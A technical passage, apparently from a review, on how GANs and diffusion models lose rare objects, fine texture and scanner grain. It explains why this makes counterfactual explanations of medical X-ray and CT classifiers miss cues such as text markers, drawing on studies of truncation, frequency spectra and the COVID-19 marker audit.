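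The FSD can be low even when the generator drops an object, if that object is small or rare. If the object fills a share $a$ of the picture in a fraction $p$ of the images, independently of everything else, dropping it adds $p^2a^2$ to the FSD through the difference in means and $p(1-p)a^2$ through the difference in variances, for a total of $pa^2$. Losing an object that fills 10% of the picture in half of the images therefore adds 10,000 times as much as losing one that fills 0.5% of the picture in one image out of fifty. A letter on an X-ray would also affect the FSD only if the segmentation network had a separate class for it.

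Averages over thousands of images do not show what happens to a particular photograph. For that, Bau and colleagues needed reconstructions. Since searches over the latent code of a deep generator get stuck, they split the generator into its early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a block $G_f$ containing all the later ones:

$$G(z) = G_f(r), \qquad r = g_n(\cdots g_1(z))$$

Their method, layer inversion, searches for the intermediate values $r$ instead of the code $z$. Every image in range(G) is also in range(G_f), because the early layers turn any $z$ into an $r$, and $G_f$ generates the image from that $r$. The reverse may not hold, since $G_f$ also accepts values of $r$ that no $z$ produces. So if $G_f$ cannot reproduce a fence, neither can $G$, but a good reconstruction from $G_f$ does not show that $G$ can match it.

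The search starts from an encoder's estimate and adjusts the output of each early layer, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. It reconstructed generated images almost perfectly, so Bau and colleagues attribute large errors on real photographs to the generator rather than the search. This is convincing but not quite a proof, because the penalty keeps the search near the encoder's estimate, and a real photograph may need larger adjustments than a generated one.

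The researchers' main finding was that the generators left some objects out entirely rather than drawing them badly. When the researchers reconstructed a photograph of a church with a large human figure in front, the figure was missing from the result. The parallel lines of a fence also disappeared. Sometimes a different object replaced the missing one. For example, a bedroom generator redrew a dining table with a white tablecloth so that it resembled a bed with a white sheet.

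Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator left out people. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open, but they suggest that a GAN can omit classes that are too hard to generate and still produce images of high average quality. A marker could therefore be missing because it is rare, because letters are hard to generate, or both.

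### How much later generators cover

Researchers have since developed general measures of how much of the real data a generator covers. The best known is recall, as defined in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, so that similar images lie close together. The method then draws a ball around each generated image, reaching to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the generated images. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. A related measure, coverage, puts the balls around the real images and counts those that contain at least one generated image.

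Both measures can be too high, because one generated image may account for many real ones. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) demonstrates this with 10,000 handwritten digits, initially 1,000 of each. As the researchers gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros, standard precision and recall did not change until only zeros were left. *CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which a real image is covered only if it can be paired with a nearby generated image that is not paired with any other real image.

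*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports recall and coverage for many of the same generators. In the table, the paired scores come from *CADMA* and the other two columns come from Farnia and colleagues. ADMNet-dropout and LDM are diffusion models, and the rest are GANs.

| Training images | Generator | Recall | Coverage | Paired coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
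| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.465 |
| Bedrooms | ADMNet-dropout | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.687 |
| Faces | StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.283 |
| Faces | StyleGAN-XL | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.481 |
| Faces | LDM | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.606 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.571 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | LDM | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.757 |

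StyleGAN, the best of the bedroom generators that Bau and colleagues tested, has a recall of 0.41. Newer GANs do better, and the diffusion models in the table do better still when each real image needs its own partner. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute values. Paired coverage is below 1 even for a perfect generator if the neighbourhoods are small, and recall varies greatly with the set-up. Huang and colleagues report a recall of 0.43 for StyleGAN2 on faces, while Farnia and colleagues report 0.04 for a close variant, probably because they computed the features with different networks. Huang and colleagues' own GAN reaches 0.49 by their measure, so about half of the real faces remain uncovered even with the loss that allowed a GAN to generate all 1,000 digit combinations.

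The paired count also identifies which images are missing. Applied to StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it showed that the generator failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters and made too many red cars. The generator still produced the classes "aeroplane" and "bird" but left out unusual members of them. A film with a marker is unusual within its class in the same way.

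Small training sets make mode dropping worse. Farnia and colleagues compared versions of StyleGAN-XL trained on all of ImageNet, on half and on a tenth. Recall fell from 0.74 to 0.59 and then 0.42, but coverage fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 and then 0.93, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have missed most of the decline in recall. Medical datasets are often much smaller than ImageNet, and De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, name healthcare as a field where abnormal cases are scarce.

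Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model does not solve the problem. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real images with images that four popular diffusion models generated from the same captions. The comparison used 32,000 visual concepts rather than 336 object classes, and a network had extracted these concepts from images without human labels. The models seldom produced some concepts that were common in the real images, such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents.

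### A marker on 2% of the films

Developers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. It applies the formula of the FSD to features from an image-recognition network instead of object areas. Suppose again that 2% of the films have a marker, and that the marker shifts one of these features by one standard deviation and has no other effect. If the generator drops the marker, the feature's mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations and its spread shrinks by about 0.01. The FID then rises by

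$$0.02^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0005$$

in units of the feature's variance. A faint blur that shifts the same feature by a tenth of a standard deviation on every film adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, twenty times as much. A developer who has to choose between a slightly blurry generator with markers and a sharp one without them will find that the one without markers has the better score.

Judging by eye favours the same generator. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) points out that a generator can produce good-looking samples by dropping all but a few modes. If a generator drew markers at the right rate, someone looking through 50 generated films would see one marker on average, and would have a 36% chance of seeing none.

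However, 2% of films is still 2,000 films among 100,000 patients, and the marker may determine the classifier's output on every one of them.

### Truncation

Even a generator that has learned to draw a rare cue may not show it, because many users restrict the codes they draw from. StyleGAN first converts the random code $z$ into a second code $w$, which controls the image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the paper that introduced StyleGAN, defines truncation as pulling $w$ toward its average $\bar w$:

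$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 1$ truncation changes nothing, and with $\psi = 0$ every image is the same, which for a face generator is a sort of average face. Truncation helps because unusual images are scarce in the training data, so the generator learns them poorly. Codes nearer the average avoid most of the failures, but the images vary less.

Giving up variety for image quality is often attractive. In Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, raters preferred faces made with $\psi = 0.5$ to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons. The FID, which also reflects variety, can get worse. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), it rose from about 37 to about 81 when $\psi$ fell from 1 to 0.5. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized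 Latent Space* (2020) reports that truncation removed virtually all the visible artifacts, but also turned the faces toward the camera, flattened the lighting, made facial hair much rarer and lightened skin.

Rare features suffer far more than common ones. Suppose that one coordinate of $w - \bar w$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and that a marker appears when this coordinate exceeds 2.5. Without truncation, the marker appears with probability

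$$1 - \Phi(2.5) = 0.0062$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. That is about 62 in 10,000 images. With truncation, the original coordinate has to exceed $2.5/\psi$. For $\psi = 0.7$ this is 3.57, and

$$1 - \Phi(3.57) = 0.00018$$

or about 2 in 10,000. With $\psi = 0.5$ it is about 3 in 10 million. A feature that needs only one standard deviation loses much less, falling from 16% of images to 8% at $\psi = 0.7$. Real codes are not exactly Gaussian and few cues depend on one coordinate, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

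### Truncation and under-represented groups

Maluleke and colleagues measured this effect in StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on the face dataset FFHQ. Paid annotators labeled the perceived race of people in 1,000 real photographs and judged 69% to be white, 4% Black and 27% neither. Without truncation, the generated faces had close to the same mix. With truncation at $\psi = 0.5$, the share of faces that annotators saw as Black fell from 4% to 0%, and the share they saw as white rose.

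The one-coordinate model predicts a fall of about this size. If a feature appears in the 4% of images that lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations, setting $\psi = 0.5$ reduces its share to about 0.02%.

Truncation favours whichever group is in the majority. The researchers also trained generators on sets of 12,000 faces, of which 80%, 50% or 20% were Black and the rest white, then used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 generated faces at each of 11 levels of truncation. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces generated. The classifier was right only 84% of the time, but the human annotations on FFHQ show the same pattern, so its errors are unlikely to explain the result.

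Raters may prefer truncated faces partly because of racial bias, and not only because the faces have fewer artifacts. When Maluleke and colleagues showed raters pairs of real photographs, the raters preferred the photograph of a white person over that of a Black person 55.2% of the time, and truncating FFHQ faces makes more of them white. A developer who sets $\psi$ by what looks best could therefore remove a minority from the explanations without noticing.

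### Truncation inside an explainer

Counterfactual explainers can use truncation even when they don't produce a gallery of images. Some look for useful directions in the latent space by sampling codes, moving each one a fixed step and recording the average change in the classifier's output. In the Gaussian example, a step of one standard deviation adds the marker to every image whose coordinate lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Without truncation, 6.1% of images lie in that band, but with $\psi = 0.7$ only 1.6% do. The direction's measured effect on the classifier falls to about a quarter of its untruncated value, and a weaker but more common cue can rank above it.

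A method that looks only for the directions in which the codes vary most will find the same ones with or without truncation, because truncation shrinks the variation equally in all directions. Ranking directions on the codes of real X-rays, as Atad and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, unless the encoder pulls those codes toward the average.

Encoders and searches often do, through a penalty on the distance from the average code. Suppose a coordinate would have the value $u$ in the best reconstruction of a film, and the search minimises

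$$(w - u)^2 + \lambda\,(w - \bar w)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \bar w + \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}\,(u - \bar w)$$

which is the truncation formula with $\psi = 1/(1 + \lambda)$. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.43$ has the same effect as $\psi = 0.7$. If a real film's marker puts the coordinate at 3, the search settles at 2.1, below the threshold of 2.5, and the reconstruction has no marker. The penalty has turned a cue that the generator can draw into an erased cue. Real reconstruction losses are not this simple, so the pull will differ from image to image. The penalty that Bora and colleagues put on the length of the code works in this direction, since their codes average zero.

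The penalty can also bias the edits that follow. Moving the coordinate from the average to 2.5 to add a marker adds $6.25\lambda$ to the penalty, while a change in the lungs that needs only one standard deviation adds $\lambda$. If both flip the classifier's decision, the search will change the lungs.

### Undoing the loss

Truncation does not change the generator's weights, so setting $\psi$ back to 1 and removing any penalty makes the rare images available again. However, the artifacts also return, and the explainer may still need many samples to find a marker. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* corrects the codes in a different way, which reduces artifacts while keeping much of the diversity. The loss of faces at $\psi = 0.5$ in the study by Maluleke and colleagues was reversible, since the same generator produced those faces at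 the right rate without truncation.

Changing $\psi$ cannot bring back a dropped mode, because no latent code produces it. Recovering the mode requires retraining the generator, and repeating the same procedure may not be enough. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* reports that independently trained GANs have related gaps, so a second run could well miss the same marker.

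Changing the training data is more promising. *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) computes a score for how unusual each training image is and shows unusual images to the GAN more often. In its experiments, the GAN produced the modes more evenly. The method needs no list of rare cases, but it may miss a film with a small letter if the rest of the film is ordinary, because the film has to stand out in the features used to compute the score.

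The relativistic loss of Huang and colleagues is another option, but it is not yet convenient for explaining classifiers. To keep their GAN simple, they left out the features that make it easy to find a code for a real image or to edit one attribute at a time. They advise against using the GAN directly for image editing, which counterfactual explanations require.

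## Fine texture, high frequencies and noise

A generator can lose a cue even when it reproduces every object in the image. When it redraws an X-ray, it may keep the ribs, the heart and the letter in the corner but lose the faint grain that one hospital's scanner leaves on every film. A classifier could use that grain to recognise the hospital, though a radiologist would hardly notice it was missing.

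### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes from one place in an image to the next. The broad shadow of the heart consists mostly of low frequencies, while grain and the crisp edge of a letter need high ones. The Fourier transform splits an image into striped patterns, from a few wide bands to stripes one pixel wide, and computes the strength of each. For a grey image $I$ of $H \times W$ pixels it is

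$$\hat I[k,l] = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} I[x,y]\; e^{-2\pi i\,(kx/H \,+\, ly/W)}$$

where the sum covers every row $x$ and column $y$, and $|\hat I[k,l]|^2$ is the energy of the pattern with $k$ cycles down the image and $l$ across. Averaging over all stripe directions leaves a single curve of energy against frequency, the spectrum.

In photographs this curve falls steeply. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) examined the top quarter of the frequency range in photographs of faces, where the strength of the patterns initially fell with about the fourth power of frequency.

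A weak pattern can still have a large effect on a classifier because it covers so many pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a scanner raises or lowers each pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 film by one grey level out of 255. If a linear classifier has a weight of 0.001 on every pixel, with signs that match the pattern, the pattern adds

$$1{,}048{,}576 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 4.1$$

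to the score. That is about as much as the marker added in the example with opacity, heart size and marker. But erasing the pattern adds only $(1/255)^2$, or 0.000015, to the mean squared error of a reconstruction.

### Upsampling

A generator builds a large picture from a small grid of numbers. StyleGAN2 starts with 4 × 4 positions and doubles the grid eight times to reach 1,024 × 1,024. Each doubling creates new positions to fill in, and *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) showed that the two common ways of filling them distort the image's frequency spectrum in opposite directions.

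The first way, transposed convolution, puts zeros between the existing values and then applies a learned filter. A uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a uniform row of one half plus the fastest possible alternation, also with a strength of one half. In general, if a row of $N$ values has the Fourier transform $\hat a$, the row with zeros inserted has

$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k = \hat a_{\,k \bmod N}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1$$

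so every broad shape gets an unwanted copy among the high frequencies. The second way fills each gap with the average of its neighbours, which multiplies the expression above by $1 + \cos(\pi k/N)$. This factor falls from 2 for a uniform row to 0 for the fastest alternation, so the enlarged grid starts with almost nothing at the finest scale.

Durall and colleagues confirmed both effects with a small autoencoder that halved the size of real images and enlarged them again. Transposed convolution added a lot of high-frequency noise, and interpolation left the images blurred.

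In principle, the learned filters that follow could repair the damage. In the autoencoder, one or three layers of 3 × 3 filters failed to do so, even with an extra loss that compared the spectra, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters removed most of the distortion.

In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested the generator and the discriminator separately. They first trained a generator without a discriminator to reproduce ten artificial images pixel by pixel. The images had two equally strong groups of patterns, one at about 10% of the highest frequency and one at about 80%. When the generator upsampled by inserting zeros, it learned both groups at the same speed but also produced checkerboard patterns. When it upsampled by linear interpolation, it reproduced the higher-frequency group poorly throughout training, and its final squared error was more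 than 50 times as large. Adding a loss on the spectrum removed the checkerboards but did little for the interpolating generator, so excess detail was easier to correct than missing detail.

### Losses that favour the average

Encoders, searches and CycleGANs usually rely on a loss that compares pixels, which can give a smooth picture a better score than a realistic one. Suppose a grain pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the latent code contains no information about which. If the generator outputs either value, the squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2. If it outputs 0, the average of the two values, the squared error is always 1, so the expected loss is lowest when the picture has no grain.

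Faint patterns also contribute little to the loss. With the definition of $\hat I$ above, the mean squared error between an image and its reconstruction $\tilde I$ is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\big(I[x,y]-\tilde I[x,y]\big)^2 = \sum_{k,l}\big|\hat I[k,l]-\hat{\tilde I}[k,l]\big|^2$$

If a band of frequencies holds 0.1% of the image's energy, omitting the whole band adds 0.1% of that energy to the training loss. Small improvements to the broad shapes can reduce the loss by much more.

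### What the discriminator contributes

The adversarial loss ought to help, since a discriminator can reject a picture for being too smooth. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator and used the discriminator's gradient to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. On the artificial images, low- and high-frequency patterns improved at about the same pace, so high frequency alone was not the obstacle. The discriminator gave poor guidance wherever patterns were weak. In photographs the weak patterns are mostly the fine ones, which makes the discriminator appear unable to detect fine detail.

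*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) seems to contradict this. It reports discriminators that made the same predictions from the high frequencies alone as from the whole image, and treats this as a shortcut. Both findings can hold if discriminators respond to large high-frequency errors, such as checkerboards, but give the generator little guidance on faint patterns. A scanner's grain would then be among the last things the generator learns to reproduce.

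### Random noise and a scanner's pattern

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 have a separate mechanism for fine texture. At each layer, they add random noise to the internal values, drawn separately for each pixel and scaled by a learned strength. *Towards Universal Texture Synthesis by Combining Texton Broadcasting with Noise Injection* (2022) explains that this separates local random variation, such as skin texture, from global features such as pose.

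Drawing fresh noise for each picture produces believable grain, but not the grain of a particular scanner. If a detector makes the same pixels slightly too bright on every film, this noise will match that pattern only by accident, so the generator would have to learn the pattern through its ordinary weights. But if a classifier responds only to how grainy a film is, the right amount of noise may be enough to reproduce the cue.

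A search can also adjust the noise until the reconstruction matches the real film. This preserves the scanner's pattern, but if the explainer then edits only the latent code, every counterfactual image keeps the same pattern as a copied cue.

### Too much energy or too little

Spectral studies consistently show that generated images have too much or too little fine detail, depending on the generator. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) makes the fairest comparison, using 10,000 images from each of five GANs and five diffusion models trained on the same bedroom photographs.

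| Generator | High frequencies compared with real images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, StyleGAN, ProjectedGAN, Diff-ProjectedGAN | Too strong | Ricker and colleagues |
| Diff-StyleGAN2 | No such excess | Ricker and colleagues |
| DDPM, IDDPM, ADM (diffusion) | Clearly too weak | Ricker and colleagues |
| PNDM (diffusion) | Somewhat too weak | Ricker and colleagues |
| LDM (diffusion with an autoencoder) | An excess like that of the GANs, but also some shortfall toward the top | Ricker and colleagues |
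| StyleGAN2 | A peak at the very highest frequencies | Schwarz and colleagues |

Ricker and colleagues suspect that LDM's high-frequency excess comes from its autoencoder, which is trained adversarially, like a GAN. They trace the high-frequency shortfall in diffusion models to the training loss. Fine detail forms in the last denoising steps, which are the hardest to learn, and the usual loss gives those steps less weight than an exact likelihood would.

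The differences are large enough to identify individual images. Dzanic and colleagues fitted the top quarter of each image's spectrum with

$$c(k) \approx b_1\left(\frac{k}{0.75}\right)^{b_2}$$

where $k$ is the frequency as a share of the maximum, $b_1$ is the strength of the fine detail and $b_2$ is the rate at which it changes with frequency. From these two numbers, a simple classifier told real faces from the output of five generators with 99.2% accuracy at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. VQ-VAE2, a type of autoencoder, had the least high-frequency content of the five, and another autoencoder, ALAE, had the most. (The VQ-VAE2 result is based on only 17 different images.) At 256 × 256 pixels, accuracy fell to 88.8%.

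Schwarz and colleagues gave StyleGAN2 a second discriminator that received only the spectrum. With this change, the accuracy of a classifier that used spectra alone to separate real from generated images fell from 92% to 80% for cats, from 92% to 66% for dogs and from 99% to 94% for human faces, where chance is 50%. The FID got worse on all three datasets, most on dogs, where it rose from 7.4 to 12.1.

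A generator that produces too much fine detail shows a scanner's grain no better than one that produces too little, because the excess comes from the generator's own layers. Even a perfect spectrum would not prove that the grain is right, because the spectrum measures how strong the patterns are, not where they are. In the ten-image experiment, the spectral discriminator corrected the spectrum, but the images looked worse.

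*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) finds differences between real and generated images at middle frequencies as well as the highest ones, and reports that generators have particular trouble with detail along diagonals.

### What newer architectures changed

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) introduced StyleGAN3 to fix a related defect in StyleGAN2, where fur and hair tend to stay at the same pixels while the animal or face moves. StyleGAN3 uses much better upsampling filters, smooths the by-products of each layer and removes the random noise inputs. The spectra of its images closely match those of the training data, and its FID on aligned faces is 2.79, compared with 2.70 for StyleGAN2.

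StyleGAN3's images still have some flaws in fine detail. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) found bands in the skin texture of nearly every picture in the model's curated gallery, and one face that it examined closely had no eyelashes. *Towards Universal Texture Synthesis by Combining Texton Broadcasting with Noise Injection* found noise inputs, which StyleGAN3 discarded, highly beneficial for textures.

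StyleGAN3 could even be worse at showing a scanner's pattern. A faulty detector element affects the same pixel whatever the patient's position, so its trace should stay in place while the anatomy moves. Karras and colleagues designed the generator to prevent this. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with low-quality JPEGs and jagged pixel graphics, and think a generator may benefit from information about the pixel grid in those cases.

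Diffusion models also reproduce fine detail imperfectly. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) finds that their images are usually smoother than real ones and that the difference grows toward high frequencies. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and finds that more detailed prompts improve the broad structure of the images but hardly their fine texture.

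One of their experiments isolates what is lost during reconstruction. Many of these models work on compressed images and use an autoencoder to convert them back into pixels. The researchers passed 100,000 real ImageNet photographs through three such autoencoders without generating anything new, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. They repeated this with only the low or only the high frequencies of the images.

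| Training images | Accuracy, whole images | Accuracy, low frequencies only | Accuracy, high frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Rebuilt by the Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Rebuilt by the SDXL autoencoder | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Rebuilt by the Flux autoencoder | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Accuracy fell by about three points on whole images but by about fourteen on fine detail. Some of the drop could come from artifacts the autoencoders added, as well as from detail they lost. The autoencoders from Flux (2024) and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) did equally well.

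Losing high-frequency detail may be a sensible compromise for ordinary image generation. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) concludes that the highest frequencies contribute little to image quality and can interfere with encoding other detail, so its method filters them out early in training. But an explainer has to reproduce whatever the classifier uses, even if it doesn't affect image quality.

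### Classifiers that use fine detail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split small photographs into low-frequency and high-frequency versions. To a person, the low-frequency version looked almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency version was nearly unrecognisable. In eight examples, a network trained on ordinary photographs identified the object correctly from the high-frequency version but misidentified it from the low-frequency version.

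The researchers selected those eight examples, so they prove that it can happen but not that it is common. Networks trained only on the same high-frequency band scored 10.0% on ordinary test photographs, which is chance level for ten classes, while networks trained on the low frequencies scored 75.2%. The networks clearly learned less from fine detail, although the comparison is a little unfair because the test photographs were full of low frequencies that the first group had not been trained on.

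When Wang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from 5,000 photographs, an object detector's average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5%. Removing them also makes small objects hard for people to recognise, but on 1,684 images the detector recognised some objects better after the filtering, for no reason that a person could see.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources. They then trained networks on X-rays with the low frequencies filtered out. Performance stayed high even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

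Networks trained on heavily blurred films also predicted race well, so race is not a purely high-frequency cue. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole. Body-mass index, disease labels and breast density explained little of the result. Gichoya and colleagues did not identify the features responsible.

These networks were trained to predict race, so the experiment shows that fine detail contains information about race but doesn't establish whether a pneumonia classifier uses it. If one does, its explainer would have to draw a difference that experts have been unable to find or name.

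### CT scans that passed as real

Kalantar, Hindocha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-contrast CT synthesis using patch-based cycle-consistent generative adversarial network*, compared human and machine judgements of the same kind of synthetic CT image. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before a scan to make blood vessels stand out, and mixing scans with and without the agent can disturb a classifier. The researchers trained a CycleGAN to remove the agent's effect, using scans of COVID-19 patients from more than 25 British centres.

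Two radiologists and a clinical oncologist judged 100 synthetic and 100 real slices. They mistook 67% of the synthetic slices for real. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.06. The readers tended to answer "real", which inflates the 67%, but two of them were barely better than chance even allowing for that. The third did better, recognising 62% of the synthetic slices and 80% of the real ones.

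The researchers extracted 24 numerical features, such as measures of texture, from the diseased part of the lung and used them to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They tried seven types of classifier on the original scans and on the same scans after processing by the CycleGAN. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.92 on the originals and between 0.75 and 0.82 on the processed scans. All seven classifiers did worse on the processed scans, but with only 40 patients in the validation set, the drop was statistically significant for just one, a support vector machine whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

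Lost texture may not be the only reason. Half of the COVID-19 patients had received the contrast agent, compared with 30% of the others, so a classifier using contrast alone would have an AUC of $(1 + 0.5 - 0.3)/2 = 0.6$. The CycleGAN may have removed this weak shortcut along with the useful detail.

Scans taken without the agent provide cleaner evidence because the CycleGAN should have left them unchanged. Its training included an identity term for that purpose. Yet some of the 24 features changed considerably, one by up to 500%, although the difference was not visible. The generator processed each scan in small overlapping blocks and averaged the overlaps, which may have smoothed the texture further.

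The GAN explainer of Mertes and colleagues has the same basic architecture as the model of Kalantar and colleagues, which was not built as an explainer. Radiologists who approve the explainer's pictures as realistic have confirmed only that the pictures contain what radiologists look for. If a classifier uses scanner grain and the generator removes it, the picture can look perfect even though the classifier's output has already changed for a reason that nobody can see.

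### Cues that are drawn but invisible

A viewer can miss a cue even when the generator draws it correctly. Suppose an explainer can add and remove the one-grey-level scanner pattern, and removing it flips the classifier's decision. The explanation then contains the correct cue, but the two images look identical to the viewer.

Subtracting the reconstruction from the counterfactual and amplifying the difference can make such a pattern visible. Both pictures contain much the same generator artifacts, which largely cancel out. Subtracting the real film instead would leave mostly fine detail that the generator failed to reproduce.

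Viewers may see the pattern without understanding it. An engineer might trace a regular grid to a particular detector, but experienced radiologists could make nothing of the filtered X-rays in the race study. In such cases, viewers can learn at most from an amplified difference that the classifier responds to fine texture.

A web page that compresses or shrinks the pictures could also erase a high-frequency cue that the explainer had drawn correctly. Dzanic and colleagues found that JPEG compression at 95% quality, a common default, considerably changed the high frequencies of generated faces. At 85%, the spectra of images from StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and ALAE were practically indistinguishable from those of real photographs.

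### Flips caused by imperceptible noise

A generator that can draw fine grain can also arrange it into faint noise that reverses the classifier's decision but has nothing to do with any scanner. Classifier-guided training rewards the generator for reversing the decision, and the terms that keep the copy close to the original penalize faint changes least. In the linear example, changing each pixel by one grey level moves the score by 4.1 with a squared error of 0.000015. Clearing the lungs by changing a fifth of the pixels by 0.1 each gives a squared error of 0.002, about 130 times as large. The discriminator is unlikely to prevent this noise, since it gives little guidance on faint patterns.

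Wang and colleagues connect this weakness to classifiers' use of high frequencies. If a prediction depends on detail that people cannot see, changing that detail can alter the prediction without visibly changing the image. They add that such detail can be informative and carry over to new images, so an imperceptible change that alters a prediction is not necessarily meaningless. It can therefore be hard to tell a real scanner cue from noise tailored to the classifier. A pattern is more likely to be a scanner cue if it also occurs in real films from one source but not in those from another.

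Making the classifier less sensitive to fine detail reduces the problem but produces a different classifier, and explaining that one reveals little about the classifier a hospital uses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, raised accuracy from 0.3% to 40.3% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6% to 70.7%.

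Noise can also keep visible cues out of an explanation. If the explainer can flip the classifier's decision on every film by adding a faint pattern, it doesn't need to change the marker, even if its generator draws markers perfectly. Blocking high-frequency changes would force the explainer to make visible ones, but it would also rule out every explanation that involves a scanner's grain.

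## Text markers, hair and other artifacts in medical audits

Generators can reveal artifacts, as the GANs of DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters in the corners of COVID-19 X-rays. But conditions in that audit were unusually favourable, and two other medical audits show that generators can hide artifacts when conditions are less so.

### Why the GANs displayed the markers

DeGrave and colleagues took their COVID-19-positive films from a collection of 408 and their negative films from a collection of 112,120. They trained a CycleGAN to turn each kind of film into the other and looked at what it changed. The lungs became cloudier when the GAN added COVID-19 and clearer when it removed the disease, as a radiologist would expect. The GAN also frequently added or removed markers and other annotations, and it changed the brightness at the edges of the films, which depends on the patient's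 position and the direction of the X-rays through the body.

A GAN can drop a mode because the discriminator never sees the missing images among the generated ones. A copied marker does appear on the generated images, so the discriminator can penalise it. Suppose a style of marker appears on a share $p$ of the films that the GAN receives and a share $q$ of the films that it should imitate. If the generator copies the marker and gets everything else right, the best possible discriminator gives a generated film with that marker the score

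$$D^* = \frac{q}{q + p}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the discriminator cannot tell the film from a real one.

| Films with the marker, starting class | Films with the marker, target class | Score of a film with a copied marker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The COVID-19 data were close to the first row, because the difference in marker style is visible even in each source's average image. A film with the wrong source's marker looked fake, so the GAN had to replace the marker.

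In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School, Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, calls such a perfect link between source and label worst-case confounding. Many shortcuts are weaker. A marker on 60% of one class and 40% of the other would alone give a classifier an AUC of 0.6, which is enough to be useful. But a GAN that copied the marker would still score 0.40, so training would put little pressure on it to change the marker.

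A CycleGAN has much less effect when its two sets of films come from the same collection. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained CycleGANs on films from one large dataset, MIMIC-CXR. For each disease, they used 2,000 films that a classifier scored as clearly positive and 2,000 that it scored as clearly negative. The CycleGANs reversed the classifier's prediction on 43% of films for an enlarged heart, 49% for pleural effusion and 57% for edema (fluid in the lungs). The criterion was strict, as the predicted probability had to move by more than 0.8, but radiology residents who watched the films change also often commented that they could see no difference.

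### What the marker swap measured

The GANs in the COVID-19 audit were trained only on the X-ray films, so DeGrave and colleagues had to swap the text markers to find out whether their classifiers used them.

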